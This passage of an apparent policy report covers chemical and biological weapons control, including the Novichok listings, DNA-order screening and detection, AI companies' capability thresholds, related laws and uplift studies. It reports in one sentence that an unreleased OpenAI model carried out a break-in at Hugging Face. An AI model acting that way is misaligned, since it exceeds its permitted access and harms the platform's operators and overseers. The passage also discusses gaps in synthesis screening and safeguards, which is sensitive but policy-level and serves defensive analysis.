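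The lists stayed unchanged for more than twenty years. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English town of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. Both survived. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with Skripal, died after contact with the same agent in a discarded bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The OPCW sent a team to collect its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed which chemical it was.

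Novichoks were not on the lists, although Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz write that these governments kept quiet to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid advertising a new class of weapon. A public list helps inspectors, but anyone else can also use it to learn which chemicals are dangerous enough to control.

In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia made a rival five-part proposal the following month. In January 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council backed the first proposal but could not agree on one part of the Russian one. Russia then formally objected to the first, so both went to the annual meeting of all member states. Russia dropped the disputed part in September, and in November the members approved both proposals by consensus. TribLive's *Chemical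 weapons watchdog adds novichok to banned list* reports that the change passed without a vote. The change came into force on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020), 27 months after the attack on Skripal.

About ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok, one that was not on the amended list. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". Kelle still thinks the lists are useful for inspection, but he wants member states to reaffirm the general ban behind them. He adds that a chemist can usually tell whether a chemical belongs to a listed family, but many of the officials who enforce the convention are not chemists, and no one can learn the owner's intentions from a list.

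In Navalny's case, identifying the poison was easier than getting Russia to answer questions about it. Britain and 44 other countries formally questioned Russia in October 2021. Russia quickly replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address the questions. The countries could have demanded a special inspection but did not, and Kelle doubts that one would have proved who was responsible.

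Navalny survived that poisoning but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, the five governments said in their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) that their laboratories had found a toxin from South American frogs in samples from him, and that poisoning was "highly likely" to have killed him. Russia called this absurd and argued that the toxin falls outside the convention, so the OPCW cannot consider the matter (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*). The legal argument is hard to reconcile with the general-purpose criterion, which applies to toxins too. The five governments are hostile to Russia and relied on their own laboratories, so their claim would be stronger if the OPCW had independently confirmed it.

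Losing the ability to inspect would probably change the risk more slowly than losing time in an epidemic. Inspection works partly by deterrence, but a government that no longer feared discovery would still need years to build a weapons programme. Other governments might learn of it from defectors or spies in the meantime.

### Suppliers and DNA orders

Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If it finds a match, it asks who wants the DNA and why rather than automatically refusing, because vaccine researchers and others have good reasons to order such material.

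Companies screen orders because an order is one of the few chances an outsider has to see what a secret project involves before it has produced anything. A company may stop the project by refusing the order, or expose it by reporting the order to the police. Screening also protects companies from unknowingly supplying an attack.

Several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common screening standards, but at the end of 2025 screening was still voluntary in most countries. British guidance published in October 2024 recommends screening but does not require it. Under an American framework from April 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. His administration's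 *AI Action Plan*, published that July, still called for enforceable screening requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening in the European Union.

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins had opened a gap in the screening software that suppliers use. The team had already worked with the software's makers on a fix that closed most of the gap.

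If screening stopped working, the change in risk would depend on what else holds a project back. A skilled group might gain a good deal, but one without the necessary skills would gain little. Because many suppliers rely on the same few screening programs, a weakness in one program can affect a large part of the market at once, which is one of the conditions for a sharp rise in total risk. Suppliers can install a repair almost as quickly, though, if someone finds the weakness and tells them.

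### What defenders have gained

AI also helps the people who look for weapons. The OPCW working group that assessed automated laboratories also covered chemical identification in its 2026 report. Instruments record how a substance absorbs light or breaks apart as a pattern called a spectrum, which software usually compares with a library of known spectra. Like a control list, such a library covers only some substances, and when a sample matches nothing in it, a specialist has to identify the sample.

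AI models can make that boundary less sharp in two ways. Some predict a chemical's spectrum from its structure, so a library can include millions of substances that nobody has measured. Others work backwards from a spectrum to the structures most likely to have produced it. The working group thinks such predictions could let the OPCW and its members prepare for a new agent before anyone uses it. They could also help with the chemicals added to Schedule 1 in 2020, about which little public information exists.

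The group also recommends studying sensor fusion, which combines readings from several instruments. It works best when the instruments measure different properties, because whatever causes a false alarm in one is then unlikely to cause one in another. If two sensors each give a false alarm once in a hundred readings, independently of each other, both will give one together only once in ten thousand. But requiring both to go off means missing more real releases. If each detects a real release 95% of the time, both will detect it only about 90% of the time. More sophisticated systems calculate a probability from all the readings instead of just counting alarms, as a European Union project called EU-SENSE did with fixed and mobile chemical sensors.

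These methods are promising but largely unproven. Several of the working group's examples come from other fields, such as diagnosing lung cancer and telling real smoke from e-cigarette vapour. The group wants the OPCW's partner laboratories to check the models against reference samples, because evidence of a treaty violation has to withstand legal challenge.

For diseases, the most important advance in detection is probably genetic sequencing. An ordinary test detects one particular pathogen, whereas sequencing can read any genetic material in a sample, including that of an unexpected pathogen. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has sequenced samples from volunteers arriving at American airports since 2021, and later added aircraft wastewater. The programme found one new version of the Omicron variant a week before anyone else in the country reported it, and another about six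 weeks before.

The benefit of responding a week earlier depends on how fast the disease spreads. If each case infects two others on average (R = 2) and there are three days between rounds of infection, an approximation from Fraser and colleagues gives a doubling time of about two days, so a response that starts a week earlier faces roughly a tenth as many cases. With ten days between rounds, it faces about half as many.

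But a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus around 11 January 2020, less than two weeks after the authorities in Wuhan first reported the outbreak, and laboratories had tests within days. Most governments still waited until March to take strong measures. Treatment was also delayed. The OPCW group reports that BenevolentAI took 48 hours to identify an existing drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, but American regulators did not authorise its emergency use until November 2020.

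It is unclear whether defenders will gain more from AI than attackers. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve both detection and the weapons themselves. After five workshops with specialists, they published a list of research questions, which suggests that the field is far from estimating which side will gain more.

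### Whether physical detection has a threshold

Control lists create sharp legal thresholds that need not match any threshold in risk. The chemicals added in 2020 did not become more poisonous on 7 June, when the new duties began. Physical detection is usually more gradual. Although an alarm either sounds or doesn't, engineers choose the level that triggers it, and better instruments raise the chance of a correct alarm little by little.

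Having several chances to notice a weapon also makes the rise in risk smoother. Suppose a project faces three independent checks, each of which would catch it half the time. It gets past all three 12.5% of the time, and removing the checks one by one raises this to 25%, 50% and then 100%. The risk rises steeply, but it doubles at every step, so there is no threshold. The result is different if one check catches far more projects than the others. If one check catches 99% of projects and two others catch 10% each, losing the strong one makes undetected projects a hundred times as common, while losing a weak one makes them only about 11% more common.

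Inspection has never been a strong check on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union hid how large its programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Making a state's biological programme somewhat harder to find would therefore add less risk than doing the same for a chemical programme, because routine inspections exist for chemical weapons.

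Physical detection has a tipping point only for contagious diseases, and better detection can move that point. In the COVID-19 example, perfect isolation of people with symptoms still left each case infecting about 1.8 others. If testing had also prevented half of the infections spread by people without symptoms, each case would have infected about 0.9 others, and the outbreak would have shrunk.

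## The thresholds written into AI safety rules

Like the lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, safety rules for AI turn a question of degree into a yes-or-no question. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer must put certain safeguards in place. But the abilities named in AI rules, such as helping a novice make a weapon, are much harder to test for than a listed chemical, which a laboratory can identify.

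### The if-then idea

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the general case for such rules in 2024. In his main example, a company finds that its model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and must then make sure ordinary users can't easily get that help. People who disagree about whether AI will ever become this dangerous can still agree on what should happen if it does. A company that expects no danger also gives up little by agreeing to such a rule, because it doesn't expect the condition to be met.

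In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky called such abilities "tripwires" and sketched a list of them, including expert-level advice on chemical and biological weapons. Because waiting for proof that a model had reached a tripwire could mean waiting for an attack, he proposed pairing tripwires with easier tests that any model with the dangerous ability ought to pass. A model that fails these tests probably lacks the ability, but if it passes, its developer can't rule the ability out. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

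Some companies already had rules of this kind, which they call safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which 9 of 12 published policies had capability thresholds and 8 had conditions for halting development.

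The National Academies adapted the idea to biology in a 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. A shortage of suitable data limits what biological design tools can do, so the Academies recommended watching the data as well as the tools. If someone collects a certain kind of dataset, officials should watch for the capability it might make possible, and if that capability appears, they should watch for what people produce with it. This could give a warning before there is a finished model to test.

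RAND's December 2026 framework applies if-then rules to biological tools. Berke, Lee and colleagues find that no mechanism yet ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools, and that existing rules cannot respond to new hazards in near real time. The companies' frameworks are of limited help because they mostly cover general-purpose models. Many biological tools come from university laboratories that have no safety framework, so governments and research funders would be responsible for much of the required response.

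### What the four largest frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google's are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Meta's are in the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier policy that had a different name.

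| Company and level | Who gets the help | Weapon | Baseline for comparison | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated | Filters, vetted access for exempt users, protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | New, with potential for harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 | The same protections for more kinds of use, plus advice to policymakers |
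| OpenAI, High | Novices | Known | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does all the work | New and highly dangerous, or any regulated agent if the model does all the work | None stated | Safeguards during development too |
| Google, tracked level | People with low to medium resources | Any that could do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Risk assessment before release |
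| Google, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Any that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | Risk assessment with a safety case, and stronger security |
| Meta, CB 1 | People with low or moderate skill | Known, medium impact | No general-purpose AI | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Meta, CB 2 | Skilled, well-resourced groups | High impact, equivalent to known agents | No general-purpose AI | As for CB 1 |
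| Meta, CB 3 | Skilled groups with extensive resources | New biological weapons | No general-purpose AI | As for CB 1 |

If releasing a model could substantially contribute to one of these outcomes, Meta must put safeguards in place before release. If continued development alone could do so, Meta must control the risk before continuing.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. It repeats the High and Critical levels almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is close to Anthropic's description. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one.

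The baselines matter because small gains add up. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model. A company that compared each model only with the last one would see only a small change each time, yet after eight models the attacker's chance of success would have more than doubled. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this problem, but it becomes harder to use over time, since even ordinary search engines now give answers written by AI.

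Google starts from a fixed baseline but allows a moving one later. When its staff decide whether they can release a model that has crossed a threshold, they may consider whether a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. If so, releasing Google's model would add little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

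### Google's tracked levels

Google added the tracked level in version 3.1. It covers the same people as the critical level but smaller harms, and Google doesn't attach a number to either "significant" or "severe". Unlike the tracked level, the critical level requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

The tracked level can serve as an early warning, because a model will probably be able to help with a small attack before it can help with a large one. Google's staff also set a separate "alert threshold" for the critical level, based on test results and expert opinion, to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, they can move the threshold.

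A series of thresholds suits a steep rise in risk better than a single threshold, because the safeguards can grow with the danger. A series would also help with a sudden jump in risk, but only if the lower thresholds happened to come well before the jump.

### What happens when a model reaches the line

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version of Anthropic's policy matched each level of capability with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not have those safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

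Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The change makes little practical difference for known weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. The gap is wider for novel weapons, where Anthropic recommends security that could probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but promises only to keep its own protections at least as strong as they are now.

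A company may also have a safeguard but not use it everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lapse lasted 11 months. Anthropic disclosed it in its own August 2026 risk report. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but these chats went unfiltered even though the threshold had already led Anthropic to adopt the filters.

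OpenAI applied its highest level, Critical, in cybersecurity before it did in biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Three and a half weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

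By then OpenAI was already changing the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to Astra and to a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. It was still working on rules for training in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. These changes mainly concern security and the models' behaviour, and OpenAI has not announced new wording for chemical and biological weapons.

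Companies often act when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, without waiting for proof. OpenAI describes this as a deliberate margin of safety, and both it and Anthropic first applied their lower biological thresholds this way. The practice is sensible, but when a threshold counts as crossed then depends partly on the tests. If a test becomes too easy for new models, the company can no longer use it to rule out a crossing and may have to act even though the danger has barely changed.

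### Capability, outcome and risk

A company can define its threshold by what a model can do, by the harm it wants to prevent, or by how much the model adds to the risk. OpenAI's High level is a capability threshold, which a model reaches if it can help a novice make a known weapon. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the spread of known weapons to less skilled people, and works backwards to the ways a model could contribute. It reasons that the outcomes worth preventing change more slowly than models' abilities.

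Google's critical level comes close to being a risk threshold because it refers to additional expected harm, though it gives no figure. Anterola and colleagues compare Google's and OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks. They class Google's as based on outcomes and note that a model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google's.

If ten groups a year tried to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a model that doubled this chance might well count as giving "meaningful" help under a capability threshold. It would raise the expected number of successful attacks from one in a thousand years to one in five hundred. The model would add an average of 0.1 deaths a year if each successful attack killed 100 people, and 1,000 a year if each killed a million.

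Risk ultimately matters most, but nobody can measure it for biological attacks. Capability is easier to test, though a capability threshold can be set too high or too low. Anterola and colleagues therefore follow an earlier proposal to use risk estimates to set capability thresholds, and then to base decisions about each model on those thresholds.

Even a capability threshold can be very vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, notes that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (100 in a million) to make a weapon, or enabling all of them.

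### The lines in law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't ban models that pose such risks.

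New York's RAISE Act now also sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the version the state's legislature first passed in June 2025. The number fell because the governor wanted the law to match California's, not because anything about weapons or AI had changed.

Whether a threshold counts injuries matters a good deal for chemical weapons. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, far fewer than 50, but it would probably meet a threshold that also counted serious injuries. OpenAI's legal framework mentions only deaths and financial losses, so it is narrower than the Californian definition on this point.

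The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define their own levels of risk, and the code does not specify a number of deaths. The levels must be measurable and based on capability, and at least one must be a level that the model has not yet reached. Meta declined to sign the code.

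All these laws draw partly on the companies' own policies, which GovAI describes as a foundation for them. California's law is slightly circular, because it requires a developer to follow a framework that the developer wrote and can change, as long as it publishes its reasons.

The legal and company thresholds also concern very different amounts of harm. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. The pandemic caused roughly 22 million excess deaths, more than 400,000 times the 50 in the Californian law. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense in this policy and deals with the legal definition in a separate document.

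### How far the companies agree

Anterola and colleagues compared the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in July 2026 and found that the lower thresholds have converged. Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, OpenAI to novices and Google to people with low to medium resources, and all three seem to mean roughly the same kind of person. Meta's first level is similar.

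The three companies' thresholds agree mostly on who gets the help, and differ on how much harm the weapon must be able to do. Anthropic's lower threshold requires serious potential for catastrophic damage, Meta's covers weapons of medium impact, and OpenAI's sets no minimum harm. A model that helped novices make a weapon that could kill 20 people might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

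The companies agree much less on the upper thresholds. Google has no equivalent, and OpenAI had not published tests for when a model reaches its Critical level for biology. Anthropic has revised its policy since version 3.2, the one Anterola and colleagues used, but the new wording has not reduced the disagreement. Anthropic now asks whether a model can replace one of the few hundred best specialists in the world. Meta asks whether a model can "meaningfully accelerate" work on a new agent, which it could do just by saving experts some time.

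Anthropic revised the wording after criticising it in public. The old threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it acknowledged that on a literal reading many existing models already gave such help, but added that this reading "does not map on to the safety risks that our RSP focuses on". It also said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold.

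Anthropic changed the upper threshold on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern". The current text covers somewhat smaller disasters, since harm comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but a model must provide much more help to reach the threshold. The wording of the lower threshold did not change.

It seems more likely that Anthropic was fixing bad wording than loosening the rule. A biology textbook gives "significant help" to an expert team, so the old threshold was useless if read literally. A sceptic could still object that models that crossed the old threshold on a literal reading do not necessarily cross the new one. Anthropic both wrote the rule and decided what it had meant by it, so outsiders have to take its word.

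Anterola and colleagues had hoped to replace such wording with a number that every company could use. They describe a possible biological threshold, for which experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. The threshold would be crossed if, for example, the chance of a complete attack more than doubled in at least a tenth of the simulations. Most of the gain would also have to come at the binding steps, because models already do so well on the informational ones that further gains there would change little.

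Nobody can apply this yet, because the expert estimates for the binding steps don't exist. There is also no biological test that covers a whole attack, is still hard enough to tell models apart, and is accepted by several companies. A European group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this. Even if it succeeds, a number based on mass-casualty attacks would give no information about an attack that killed 60 people, which California already counts as catastrophic.

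### Two similar models and one rule

Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, show how little a written threshold can have to do with the danger itself. They were the first models to complete the simulated 32-step cyberattack. Mythos Preview completed it more often. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be luck, but nothing suggests that Mythos Preview was the weaker model.

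OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and added the safeguards its framework requires at that level. It also set up a programme that gives vetted users greater access. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it triggered no requirements. An earlier version had listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk for which the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category without specifying either.

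Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026), but no written threshold required this. Someone looking only at which rules had been triggered would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was dangerous and Mythos Preview was not. Anterola and colleagues point out that a shared rule based on completing the simulated attack would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards at the same time.

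The same caution applies to biology, where a company may announce that a model has crossed a threshold only because the company's tests can no longer rule out the ability.

### Why a rough line can still be useful

The best defence of the companies' thresholds is that a rough line drawn before the danger arrives gives people time to prepare, while an exact one might have to wait for evidence that only an attack could provide. A rough line can still be useful, just as a speed limit of 70 saves lives even though nothing special happens at 71. OpenAI notes that it published its first framework well before any model came close to these capabilities. When its models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, it could start strengthening safeguards without first arguing about whether the ability mattered.

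Setting a threshold too high is also worse than setting it too low, because a company might release a model that anyone can download and then be unable to withdraw it. When a threshold is too low, some biologists lose access to useful answers or have to prove who they are, but the company can raise it later.

The case for drawing a line early depends on how much harm a weapon could do. If a year without safeguards carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack costing $1 billion, the figure in the Californian law, preventing it would justify spending up to $1 million that year. COVID-19 cost the world more than $10 trillion by common estimates, so the same chance of another such pandemic would justify spending $10 billion. The case is therefore very strong for weapons that could start a pandemic and fairly weak for most chemical weapons.

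This defence assumes that the threshold stays fixed long enough to make a company do something it would rather not do. A rough first version will need some revision, but a company under pressure to release a model can always find something wrong with the wording. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. For now, the company that wants to release a model usually also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

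## What tests show about AI help with chemical and biological weapons

Companies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by using tests that stop well short of making a weapon. In some tests, the model or people using it answer questions about biology. In others, people plan an attack on paper, and in a few they do harmless laboratory work that resembles part of one. Companies can also look for customers who already seem to be doing something dangerous. There is less evidence the closer it comes to real harm, and AI has so far made less difference in the laboratory than on paper.

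### Answering questions

By 2025, models were outscoring most specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that come up in virus laboratories, and the best model at the time outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even on questions in their own specialities.

A model's own test score doesn't show how much a novice could do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computer-based task each. The models dated from the first half of 2025.

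Across eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them. The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with the models, which is still a large effect.

On the virology test, novices with AI models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts were at a disadvantage, however, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The comparison between the two groups of novices is more reliable, but only ten people answered the written questions, so one or two unusually good users could have changed the results.

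Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. AI didn't help on only one set of tasks, a long virology problem on which people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of a model's help would have been in finding it.

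About 90% of the participants who had access to models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would have failed against an attacker, because difficult biology questions are not always dangerous.

### Planning an attack on paper

The RAND Corporation published the first well-known controlled study of attack planning in January 2024. Teams role-played attackers planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well, and experts scored how workable their plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 teams took part and that RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect.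 The chatbots also dated from summer 2023, so the result has little bearing on current models.

OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the biologists' larger gain fits the idea that people who already know some biology get more out of a model.

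Results from Anthropic's 2025 trials came closer to a danger threshold, which the company had set at twice the unaided score. People using its models scored 1.82 times the unaided score in one trial and 1.97 times in another. In a separate trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for people with only the internet.

These ratios look more precise than they are. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. If the unaided group in the acquisition trial had averaged 32% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been 1.97 times as high, just under a doubling. A change of that size could easily happen by chance in such a small group. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning, although a company has to set its signal at some value.

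Gupta and colleagues, a team led by Amazon, ran a much larger study on an unreleased model. The 527 participants had typically taken one or two college courses in a relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. Each planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. (A radiological weapon spreads radiation without a nuclear explosion.) One group had the model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

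To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science. Amazon then added safeguards against the radiological risk, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

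The radiological result shows that the method can detect uplift, which makes the negative results for chemistry and biology more informative than RAND's. But the standard is strict, and with about 45 people per group in each field, the study could have missed smaller effects. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert opinions about what would happen.

The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. But the science in the chemical plans by people with the model was not measurably better than in those by people with a search engine. People without the model may have found equally useful material online, or people with it may have failed to turn its instruction into a better plan.

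### Working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025 and had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Earlier trials had at most ten participants. The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that companies normally add to block dangerous requests.

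The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Staff gave the participants goals and safety training but no instructions, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

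The trial's results were this uncertain because almost everyone failed. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

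AI appeared more helpful on other measures from the trial. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others after random assignment can bias the comparison. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

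Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and makes completing all three central tasks 1.3 times as likely. If AI had made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would have made completing all three about 2.7 times as likely. The trial therefore shows no sign that small gains multiply across steps, but the intervals are too wide to rule this out.

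The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. AI might help a lot with some of that work and very little with the rest. The trial tested novices, so the results may not apply to people with training.

The table sets the main results side by side. In every study, the comparison group could use the internet but not AI.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Result with AI |
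|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | Over 17%, compared with about 5% |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Quality of plans for a biological attack | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A small group | Score for planning how to acquire a biological weapon | 63%, compared with 25% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with limited training | Quality of plans for four kinds of attack | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
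| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completion of three laboratory tasks | 5.2%, compared with 6.6% |

### Why high scores can go with small practical gains

Both the acquisition trial and the laboratory trial included Claude Opus 4, so differences in model quality don't fully explain the gap between paper and laboratory results. One reason for the gap is that experts prepare the questions in a written test. They do some of the hardest work for the user by using precise technical language and including the details that matter. A novice may not realize that an experiment has failed, or know which details matter.

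Novices also have trouble recognising wrong answers. In the laboratory trial, the models gave good step-by-step guidance for growing cells but often made mistakes in the DNA assembly task. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. A trained biologist might have caught the mistakes, and Hong and colleagues give this as one reason AI seems to help experts more.

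Some of the missing skill was physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text cannot. During the trial, the people using AI came to think it helped them less than they had first believed, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

However, the trial only partly supports the idea that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Growing cells takes clean technique and practice at judging cells by eye, and the organisers had expected novices to find it hard. But more than half of the people without AI succeeded, with no teacher. Most participants failed at other tasks, including one where the models' errors were as much of a problem as the participants' lack of manual skill.

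Whether the gap lasts depends partly on whether the participants were using AI badly. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so people might do much better on computer-based tasks by learning when to trust the models. In the laboratory trial, though, people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This suggests that more use alone would not have been enough, but the evidence is not decisive because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

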